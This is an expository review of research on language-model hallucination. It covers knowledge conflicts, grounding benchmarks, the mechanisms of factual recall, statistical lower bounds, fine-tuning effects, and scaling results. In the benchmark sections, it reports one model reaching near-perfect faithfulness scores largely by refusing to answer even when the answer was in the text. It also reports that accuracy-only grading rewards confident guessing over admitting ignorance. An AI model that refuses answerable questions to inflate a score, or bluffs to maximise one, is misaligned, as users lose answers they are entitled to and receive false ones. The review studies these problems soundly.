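*ClashEval* (2024) tested how six models respond when a document conflicts with their own answer, and found that they adopted a document's error much more often than they ignored a correct document. The models kept a wrong answer despite a correct document in only 4% to 7% of cases. When the document was wrong and the model's own answer was right, Claude Opus adopted the document's error 31% of the time, GPT-4o 61% and GPT-3.5 63%. Only the first kind of error is an intrinsic hallucination, because a model that adopts a document's error is still faithful to the document.

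In a later study, *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested whether instructions can prevent either error. They first identified answers that a model gave consistently across rephrased questions, then wrote passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, the plausible alternative was Mars's gravity and the absurd one was a dance party.

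A revised version of the study included GPT-5.2. When told to use only the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its memory. GPT-5.2 had the widest gap, scoring about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. When told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its memory, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. In both tasks, the source GPT-5.2 was told to ignore still affected its answers. Conflict had little effect on a task that only required copying a sentence from the passage. Repeating the passage in the prompt made models more likely to follow it.

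Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters on six kinds of fact, including 47,299 prompts about capitals. When the prompt contradicted the remembered answer, the models kept that answer on average 58% of the time for official languages, 30% for capitals and 7% for company headquarters. A low figure can mean that a model did not know the fact. The smaller models could not name the author of any book in the test even without a conflicting prompt, so they followed the prompt partly because they had no other answer. Larger models generally kept the remembered answer more often.

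The balance between memory and the prompt also shifted with details that should not matter. Replacing a question about the capital with the opening "Of course, the capital of…" changed how often Qwen3-14B relied on memory by 95 percentage points in the detailed results, though the abstract gives a maximum of 80. Further training after pre-training reduced reliance on memory by 13 points on average in Qwen3 models but increased it by 21 in Ministral-3's instruction-tuned models. An unrelated paragraph about plant cells, placed between the false statement and the question, raised the share of answers based on the prompt from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model but lowered it by as much as 39 points in the Ministral-3 family. A fluent passage supporting the false statement made the prompt's answer more probable in all 31 models.

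Judging from these tests, models tend to follow a wrong document when it is fluent and plausible and they know little about the subject. They tend to ignore a correct one when it briefly contradicts something they learned well, or when the new information seems implausible. However, familiarity is an unreliable predictor. In 17 of the 31 models, memory prevailed more often for countries that people write about more, but this pattern disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models.

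*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's tendency to change over time was the strongest and most consistent sign that a model would resist the document, ahead of how popular the subject was. Up-to-date documents are most useful for facts that change, but an article about a change usually mentions the old situation too, which may make models more likely to resist it. Sun, Bai and Dredze cite a 2024 experiment by Kortukov and colleagues in which models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared anywhere in the document. Similarly, when Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL one statement that agreed with its memory and another that contradicted it, the model chose the remembered answer 97.6% of the time, by copying it from the prompt.

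### Errors without a conflict

Memory does not explain every contradiction. In *ClashEval*, when the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, GPT-4o gave an answer that matched neither in 5.6% of cases, more often than it kept its own answer (4.1%). For GPT-3.5 the figures were 10.2% and 5.7%.

Models sometimes contradict a text because they confuse names, dates or numbers in it. The summary that began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" combined a name and an office from the same article. Copying heads can produce such errors even when memory plays no part, since a head that attends to the wrong name will copy it as readily as the right one. In the remaining 22.5% of hallucinated spans that Sun, Zang and colleagues checked, the passage with the most attention was not the relevant one. Some of these may be such mix-ups, but the researchers did not sort them by type.

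Long inputs make the relevant text harder to find, because every extra token competes for attention. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tests models on collections of documents and scores two abilities separately: reading a fact from a single document, and declining to answer when the documents don't mention the subject. DeepSeek-V3, given 128,000 tokens of documents, read facts correctly 88.3% of the time but invented answers to 30.4% of the questions about missing information. GLM-4.6, another open model, invented answers to 10.2% of such questions at 32,000 tokens and 78.6% at 200,000. But Qwen3-Next-80B's rate fell from 40.9% to 15.2% over the same range.

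Strictly speaking, inventions of this sort are extrinsic hallucinations. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) uses the same division but adds a third score for questions that require counting, comparing or combining facts from several documents. It classes mistakes on these questions as a lack of ability rather than hallucination. Under the definition in this report, however, a wrong total is an intrinsic hallucination if the documents establish the correct total.

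A model can also read each fact in a text correctly but contradict the text by drawing a faulty inference. The earlier example, in which a model calls a man's daughter his wife's daughter-in-law, is one such error. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, so they have more places to make such errors. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) examined small reasoning models on questions with a supporting passage and found more unfaithful content in the steps than in the final answers. Some correct answers followed steps that misrepresented the passage. A test that marks only the final answer would miss these errors, and training that rewards only correct answers would also reinforce the faulty steps that preceded them.

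### Error rates on supplied documents

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google researchers that measures how well models keep to a document when writing long answers. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as a summary or a question, and an instruction to use only the document. Other models judge the response. It fails if even one claim that needs support from the prompt lacks it, or if the response is too vague to meet the request.

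In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on the second version of the benchmark. The table gives results for six of them, and their scores on a separate test of difficult factual questions asked without documents.

| Model | Responses that passed with a document | Correct answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
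| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Even the best model failed on about a quarter of the prompts. Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro recalled far more facts than its predecessor but scored lower when given documents. o3 beat Claude 4.5 Opus by a wide margin when answering from memory but lost by a similar margin when given documents. A model that recalls more facts won't necessarily keep to a text. The benchmark cannot show whether stronger memory caused any of the failures, because its documents are not designed to conflict with facts the models learned in training.

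These failure rates include unsupported additions and evasive answers, so they don't measure intrinsic hallucination alone. The all-or-nothing scoring also magnifies rare errors. If a response contained 20 claims and each had an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, about 26% of responses would fail, which is roughly the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The judges also make mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared their two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with human ratings of 320 responses. Gemini agreed with the humans 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. The humans accepted 79% of the responses, so a judge that passed every response would have agreed with them more often, though it would have caught no errors. The published figures imply that the two judges would pass about 70% on average, so the benchmark probably makes models look somewhat worse than they are. A judge's own memory can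 also interfere. Sun, Bai and Dredze describe a case in which GPT-4o marked an answer about toothache as incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although the answer was faithful to the passage.

Changing the judges makes progress hard to track. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports an early score of 83.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the first version of the benchmark, higher than any score on the second. Both versions use the same prompts, but the second has different judges and revised judging instructions, so the lower scores do not show that models have become less faithful.

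The rule against vague answers guards against models earning high faithfulness scores by refusing to answer. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports that telling models not to make things up pushed most of them towards perfect faithfulness scores on long documents. ChatGPT-5-mini achieved this largely by refusing to answer, including when the answer was in the text. A faithfulness score is therefore informative only alongside the number of questions the model answered correctly.

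Counting individual claims gives much lower error rates. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports on a study of AI Overviews, the generated answers in Google Search. One in nine claims lacked support in the answer's cited sources. That figure includes both claims that contradict the sources and claims that the sources don't mention.

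## How models come to state things they never learned

When a prompt contains no document, the answer has to come from the model's weights. Researchers have traced this process for facts that models have learned well, and their findings suggest why models still give specific answers to questions about obscure people. Separately, researchers have used a statistical argument to estimate how often such answers must be wrong.

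### How a model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct next word is "Apple". They took about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly and a similar number for GPT-J. They blocked attention between chosen positions, or set the output of chosen components to zero, and measured the effect on the prediction. The results point to three steps, similar to the stages Jin and colleagues later described.

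First, feed-forward networks in the early layers add information about the subject to the hidden state of its last token. When the researchers used unembedding to map this state to tokens for "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens were distinctive words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off the early feed-forward networks cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

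Second, attention carries the relation, here "is owned by", to the last position in the prompt. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%.

Third, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract one attribute from the enriched subject. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. In the subject's own hidden state, the right answer ranked about thousandth on average, so the heads do more than copy the strongest association. In GPT-2, at least one layer's attention output ranked the final answer first in 68% of prompts, compared with 31% for feed-forward outputs.

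### What is left when the subject is obscure

Geva and colleagues analysed only correct answers from two older models, so their experiments don't show what happens when the subject is unfamiliar. But the three steps suggest an explanation. Phrases like "was born in" are common, so the relation should reach the last position as usual and make place names likely. The subject's hidden state, however, contains little that favours one place over another.

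Suppose that, after "was born in", only four continuations are possible, and the relation alone gives them the logits below. A well-known subject from Leeds adds 4 to the logit for Leeds, and an obscure one adds nothing. (The numbers are invented.)

| Continuation | Logit from the relation | Probability, well-known subject | Probability, obscure subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 4 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
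| New York | 3 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Leeds | 2 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| purple | 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The model assigns a fairly high probability to the obscure subject having been born in London, a common birthplace. The softmax always distributes the full probability among the available tokens, even when the model has no information about the subject. An admission of ignorance is just one possible continuation, and Kalai and Vempala point out that it will be an unlikely one if sentences in the training data don't break off with a remark such as "never mind, I have no idea". Later training can make such an admission more likely, partly through components that favour abstaining over answering.

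Some real errors fit this pattern. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, repeatedly asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, where Benedict is located. The reference answer was Hubbard County, which is in Minnesota. The model's answers included four American states, Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, so it gave the right kind of place in the right country. When asked what work Scott McGrew does, the model gave answers that included film director, actor, musician and, in one sample, journalist, which is correct. That sample could reflect a weak memory or a lucky guess from a short list of common jobs.

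*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a wrong answer need not be a random guess, since models also reproduce familiar human misconceptions. In those cases, the model has a strong but false association.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala's proof that calibrated models must hallucinate on arbitrary facts relies on Alan Turing's method for estimating the "missing mass", the probability that the next item drawn from a source won't already be in the sample. Turing's estimate is the fraction of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. If many items have turned up only once, further sampling will probably keep producing new ones.

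Kalai and colleagues call this fraction the singleton rate when it is applied to training data. They define it as

sr = |S| / N

where N is the number of training examples and S is the set of questions that the data answers exactly once. An example that says "I don't know" doesn't count as an answer.

For example, suppose the training data contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Forty celebrities account for 800 of them, at 20 statements each, and the other 200 each concern a different private individual. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, because the denominator is the number of statements. Dividing by the number of people instead would give 200/240, or 83%.

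By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people missing from the training data. A model that closely imitates the source would therefore give dates for such people about 20% of the time. It would have no information about those dates, so 364 out of 365 would be wrong, and about 19.9% of all its birthday statements would be false. The 200 private individuals are used only to estimate how many people are missing, and the model may well have memorised their birthdays.

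The 2025 theorem makes this precise for questions whose answers are random and independent of one another. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate of a model trained on N examples satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of possible wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures miscalibration. With 1,000 examples, the third term is greater than 2, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate. If the singleton rate is 20% and there is no miscalibration, the error rate must be at least 7.7% with a million examples and at least 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated model can have an error rate close to the singleton rate, so no general argument could raise the minimum much further.

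The argument's predictions depend on the kind of fact. One of Kalai and Vempala's examples is a post about who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of such posts describe something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Titles of books and articles, by contrast, usually recur in CVs, catalogues and other papers. The theorem therefore does not explain why models invent references, as they notoriously do. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one cause. The theorem also does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules that a model could learn.

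Kalai and Vempala argue that many facts appear only once on the web, because public meeting notes and similar documents contain many unremarkable details that nobody repeats. Developers also remove duplicate texts from training data.

### From judging answers to generating them

Facts without a pattern are one example of a more general problem. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) relates a model's errors in generating text to errors in classifying text as valid or invalid.

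The analysis starts with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts V and errors E. The training distribution p contains only valid texts. The model's distribution is p̂, and its error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a text from E.

The classification test is an equal mixture of texts drawn from p and errors chosen uniformly at random from E. The model's probabilities serve as the classifier, which accepts a text as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The fraction of the test that it gets wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The theorem holds for any model:

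err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ is the difference between the total probabilities that p̂ and p assign to the accepted texts. If the model p̂ assigns those texts a total probability of 70% and the training distribution p assigns them 75%, δ is 0.05.

In one example, a model has never encountered a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. The classifier rejects every date because 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364. It is right about all the errors but wrong about the valid date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

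The classifier can fail by accepting errors or by rejecting valid texts. Any error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates that error at least that often. If the classifier rejects valid texts that make up 30% of the training distribution, a calibrated model produces rejected texts about 30% of the time. Few of these can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Most of that 30% must therefore be errors. The factor of 2 appears because each half of the test counts for half of the misclassification rate.

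By the theorem, a calibrated model must generate errors if valid texts are hard to classify. The converse does not hold, because a model can generate errors and still classify well. Suppose a model gives the true birthday a probability of 0.6 and one popular but false date 0.4. The classifier accepts both, so it misjudges one of the 364 wrong dates and has a misclassification rate of only 0.14%. δ and the theorem's minimum error rate are both zero, yet the model is wrong 40% of the time.

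The theorem does not settle whether models can recognise their own hallucinations. Its classifier only compares the probability a model assigns to a text with a threshold, so the theorem sets no limit on how well a model can answer when asked whether a statement is true.

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues gave a version with prompts. It replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses for any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. This version allows "I don't know" as a valid response, so adding such responses to the training data doesn't remove the problem.

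The theorem also covers errors that have nothing to do with rare facts. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it treats "She lost it and was completely out of" the same as the version beginning with "He". If the two are equally common and the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", the model must be wrong at least half the time. In a more recent example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which hide the spelling. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted one D. The researchers class the wrong counts as intrinsic hallucinations because the prompt contains the word.

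### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is informative only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training tends to make it small. If a model gave too much total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down slightly would reduce the training loss, so training would normally make that correction. GPT-4's results on multiple-choice questions support this, since the model was well calibrated after pre-training but less so after reinforcement learning.

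Finished assistants can therefore hallucinate less often than the theorem's minimum rate. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it would be a poor model of ordinary text. The theorem explains why a pre-trained model makes things up, but not why later training doesn't stop it.

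The other, simplifying assumptions are that the training data contains no falsehoods, that each response is either entirely valid or an error, and that prompts come from the same distribution in training and in use. Kalai and colleagues argue that falsehoods in the training data and a change in the prompt distribution would probably increase errors. They acknowledge that the framework doesn't distinguish a biography with one mistake from one with twenty. It also excludes cases where an answer is wrong only because of something the user meant but didn't write.

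The assumption that facts are arbitrary probably makes the singleton argument too pessimistic in some cases. Kalai and Vempala's proof requires that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others, and they concede that models may hallucinate less about people with predictable eating habits. Many real facts are partly predictable in this way. For example, a surname or a language can suggest a birthplace. Without the further assumption that unseen facts are about equally frequent, one form of their result includes a correction that grows with the size of the training data. That form is useful only where false possibilities outnumber true ones by a factor much larger than the number of training documents.

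*Innovation* (2026), a mathematical study of the original framework, points out that the framework counts a statement as a fact only if the source of the training documents can produce it. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The HalluLens definition also compares output with training data. The difference between this kind of fact and actual truth does not affect the mathematics when the data contains every relevant fact and no falsehoods, but real training data meets neither condition.

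The singleton argument largely does not apply when a model contradicts a supplied document. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for such errors, because a system could check its output against the document and discard any contradictions. A system can't check extrinsic hallucinations about rare facts this way, because the information isn't in the prompt or the weights.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

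Fine-tuning, including instruction tuning, sometimes trains a model on answers containing facts it hasn't learned. Several researchers had suggested that this teaches models to make things up, because it rewards them for producing answers their existing knowledge doesn't support. Gekhman and colleagues tested this idea on PaLM 2-S.

They first sorted factual questions by what the model could already answer. For each question they used ten different prompts, each with four worked examples, and collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt. They called a fact "Unknown" if none of the 170 answers was correct, as happened with 36% of the questions, and "HighlyKnown" if every greedy answer was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on separate questions.

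The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did little harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes, it had learned them all. Test accuracy had by then fallen from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% when half the training facts were unknown, and from 37.5% to 25.8% when all of them were. On test questions that the original model had consistently answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8% when all the training facts were unknown.

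The decline was close to linear in the number of unknown facts learned. It also appeared on question types absent from fine-tuning, so learning where places are located could worsen answers about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as evidence that the model had learned a general tendency to give unsupported answers.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), reproduces the decline in three Qwen and Llama models but points to a different cause. In the main experiment, accuracy on facts the model already knew peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new ones. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

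To find the cause, the researchers taught a model invented places and their countries. Some places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4 at any scale. This suggests that fine-tuning does more than teach a habit of answering, since that habit alone should have made both sets similarly harmful.

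Names that mixed the two styles fell in between. The model forgot more when the new names' hidden states before fine-tuning were more similar to those of real cities. This suggests that similar memories interfere with each other. Training the model to put Bergadena in Greece also raises the logit for Greece when the question is about Milan, because the two names have similar hidden states.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2 by penalising the model when its output distribution moved away from that of a copy saved early in fine-tuning. The model still learned nearly as many new facts. On a more realistic set of instructions, the same method cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

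The interference explanation has better support than the habit explanation for this effect, though the invented facts all concerned places and countries. Both studies mainly measured the loss of existing knowledge, and Kaplan and colleagues define hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model previously answered correctly. The studies therefore leave open whether fine-tuning also encourages guessing about facts a model never learned.

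In their last experiment, which bears more directly on guessing, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to all the unknown training questions with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, this model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, that is about 36 correct answers, 22 wrong ones and 41 abstentions. The ordinary model answered every question and got 43 right and 57 wrong. Teaching the model to abstain removed more than half of the errors, but the model would have scored 7 points lower on a test that counted only correct answers.

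### How grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.3, and even a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses three points. The expected score of the same guess is 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so abstaining is better. Kalai and colleagues proposed setting the penalty at t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence a model should need before answering. A guess then has a positive expected score only if its probability of being right is greater than t. A penalty of three points corresponds to a threshold of 75%.

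The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking of models. For example, two models might each know 60 answers on a 100-question test and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly.

| Scoring rule | Model that always answers | Model that abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right 1, wrong 0, abstain 0 | 72 | 60 |
| Right 1, wrong −3, abstain 0 | −12 | 60 |

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than the company's GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, on which an admission of ignorance may still score lower than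 a fairly good answer containing a hallucination.

Benchmark scores could encourage hallucination indirectly if developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by these scores, because methods that reduce guessing would then appear to make models worse. This is plausible, but comparing scoring rules doesn't measure how much hallucination this selection causes. Training can also reward guessing directly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A reward model trained on their choices then gives a convincing invention a higher score than an admission of ignorance.

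The 2026 paper tested whether a different rule would change which methods look worthwhile. It tried a simple method for reducing hallucination on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Each model answered each question twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

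They then stated the scoring rule in each question, with error penalties equivalent to 0, 1, 3 or 9 points. Kalai and colleagues call this an "open rubric". The method now improved every model's score at every penalty. Abstaining has no benefit when there is no penalty, so in that case they used a variant that picked the better of the two answers.

Telling the models the penalty for a wrong answer made them abstain more, but they still guessed too often. Without the consistency check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were correct, which is below the break-even point set by the instructions. The experiment changed only the prompts and the scoring, so it doesn't show how models would behave if developers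 trained them under such rules.

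## How hallucination varies with model size, from GPT-3 to current systems

A larger model can store more facts, so it has fewer gaps to fill with guesses. Whether it also makes fewer false statements depends on how often it declines to answer, and published hallucination rates differ in how they count these abstentions.

### Accuracy, wrong answers and abstentions

In a closed-book test, a model answers each question correctly, answers it wrongly or abstains. Accuracy is the share of all questions that it answers correctly. The share that it answers wrongly shows how often a user would get a false answer. A third figure counts wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, call this figure the hallucination rate and define it as

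i / (p + i + a)

where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct ones and a the number of abstentions.

Suppose two models take the same test of 100 questions, with no partially correct answers. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 24 |
| Abstentions | 40 | 6 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 40% | 24% |
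| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 80% |

The larger model answers far more questions correctly and makes 16 fewer errors, but its hallucination rate is 24/30, compared with 40/80 for the smaller one. The rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, however few they are. Those questions also differ between the models, and the 30 that the larger model missed are probably harder than most of the 80 that the smaller one missed.

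### Popular misconceptions and early GPT models

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), one of the first studies of the effect of model size, found that the largest models were generally the least truthful. It tested GPT-3 and three other model families at several sizes on 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, answered only "You smash a mirror." The 6.7-billion-weight version replied that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the 175-billion-weight version predicted seven years of bad luck.

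Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that repeat misconceptions in the training text. A model that learns this text better also becomes better at reproducing its misconceptions. Larger models did better than smaller ones on similarly worded questions that did not involve misconceptions.

The scoring favoured small models, because it counted any answer without a false statement as truthful, including "No comment". The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of the questions, and 87% of their answers were both true and informative. Lin and colleagues had also chosen 437 of the questions by discarding those that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which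 counted against that model. This selection probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since the largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was also 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

*HalluLens* classes errors on TruthfulQA as failures of factuality because the training data contains the misconceptions being tested. The TruthfulQA results are therefore weak evidence of how model size affects the invention of unsupported facts. *HalluLens* also found wrong reference answers in the benchmark and warns that newer models have probably seen its questions during training.

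OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) said that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on the company's own factuality tests. GPT-4 also improved on TruthfulQA, but it was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 after pre-training, and the large gain came after training on human feedback. This fits Lin and colleagues' suggestion that changing the training objective would help more than making models larger. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, so outsiders could not tell how much scale contributed.

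The report also acknowledged that GPT-4 still hallucinated facts. In one example, a multiple-choice question asks for the surname of an American rock singer called Elvis whose father was an actor. GPT-4 chose Presley, but the correct answer is Perkins.

### Training on a known set of facts

A commercial model may give a wrong answer because the fact was missing from its training data, because it failed to memorise the fact, or because the data contained the error. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, isolated failures of memory by training models from scratch on a knowledge graph, a database in which each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object. For example, the subject could be an album and the object the name of one of its tracks.

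The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion weights. The researchers gave each model a subject and a relation, and counted its answer as a hallucination if the training data did not list that answer for the pair. This test applies the training-data definition of extrinsic hallucination directly, without using Wikipedia as a stand-in for that data.

For a fixed set of facts, larger models and models trained for longer hallucinated less. But even on the smallest dataset, of about 6.5 million facts, the largest and longest-trained model still gave wrong answers about 5% of the time on facts it had seen in training. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced this to about 1.5%, but it also made models give fewer of the valid answers to questions that had several, such as who wrote a paper.

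Reaching 5% took a model about ten times larger than a standard 2022 formula recommends for that amount of data, and at least 20 passes through the data, whereas developers of large models usually make one or a few. Each fact appeared only once per pass, much like the singletons in Kalai and Vempala's argument. Their argument leaves open whether a model memorises such facts. Hron and colleagues' results suggest that seeing a fact once is often not enough to memorise it, at least for models of this size.

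When the dataset was ten times larger, a model of the same size hallucinated more often after the same number of passes through the data, because it had more facts to memorise. Ordinary text makes facts easier to memorise because it repeats many of them in different words. Every model was wrong at least half the time on facts missing from the training data, and very long training eventually raised that error rate.

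Hron and colleagues then trained detectors to flag the hallucinated answers. They built the simpler detectors by adding a small classifier to the original model, and the stronger ones by retraining all of its weights. The detectors' accuracy rose with the size of the model under test, but this is misleading because larger models made fewer errors, which raised the baseline.

The researchers therefore measured precision, the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations, and recall, the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. They plotted one against the other at different thresholds and calculated the area under the curve. This area was smaller for larger models, so they concluded that these models' remaining errors are harder to detect.

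The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Hron and colleagues state that the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on the proportion of hallucinations in the data, but precision does. Suppose a detector flags 90% of hallucinations and 10% of correct answers. If 500 of 1,000 answers are hallucinations, it flags 450 of them and 50 correct answers, so its precision is 90%. If only 50 are hallucinations, it flags 45 of them and 95 correct answers, so its precision drops to 32%. The detector separates hallucinations from correct answers equally well in both cases, and its AUROC could be identical.

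Some or all of the decline could therefore come from errors becoming rarer, and Hron and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance strongly affected the detectors. The practical problem remains, because most of the alarms would be false. But the experiment doesn't establish that a larger model's errors are harder to distinguish from its correct output. The largest model tested was also tiny by current standards.

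### False answers and refusals in HalluLens

HalluLens tested 13 models from 2024 or earlier on 5,000 of its Wikipedia questions, which the models answered from memory. It reports wrong answers as a share of the questions each model attempted, but these figures can be converted to the measures used above.

| Model | Refused | Wrong | Correct | Wrong as a share of questions not answered correctly |
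|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 18% | 30% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 12% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 40% | 40% | 67% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23% | 59% | 19% | 72% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 19% | 55% | 26% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 73% | 13% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16% | 66% | 18% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 43% | 53% | 91% |

Within each family, larger models got a smaller share of their attempted answers wrong. That share fell from 48% to 37% to 27% across the three sizes of Llama 3.1, and from 76% to 68% across the two sizes of Gemma. But the smallest Llama gave the fewest wrong answers overall, because it refused more than four questions in five. The larger Gemma model gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the smaller, but still looks slightly worse in the last column, as in the invented pair above. GPT-4o has both the highest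 accuracy and the highest figure in that column.

Training can matter more than size. Llama 3.3 70B has as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B but refused to answer far less often. Its share of correct answers was 10 percentage points higher, and its share of wrong answers was 22 points higher. The 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 differed by only 6 points in their share of wrong answers.

The results were less regular on HalluLens's questions about made-up animals, medicines, businesses and other things. The three Llama 3.1 models, from smallest to largest, treated 13%, 24% and 7% of these as real. The rate fell from 49% to 30% between the two Qwen models but stayed at about 40% in both Gemma models. Llama 3.3 70B treated 41% as real, so its greater tendency to answer also affected questions that had no answer.

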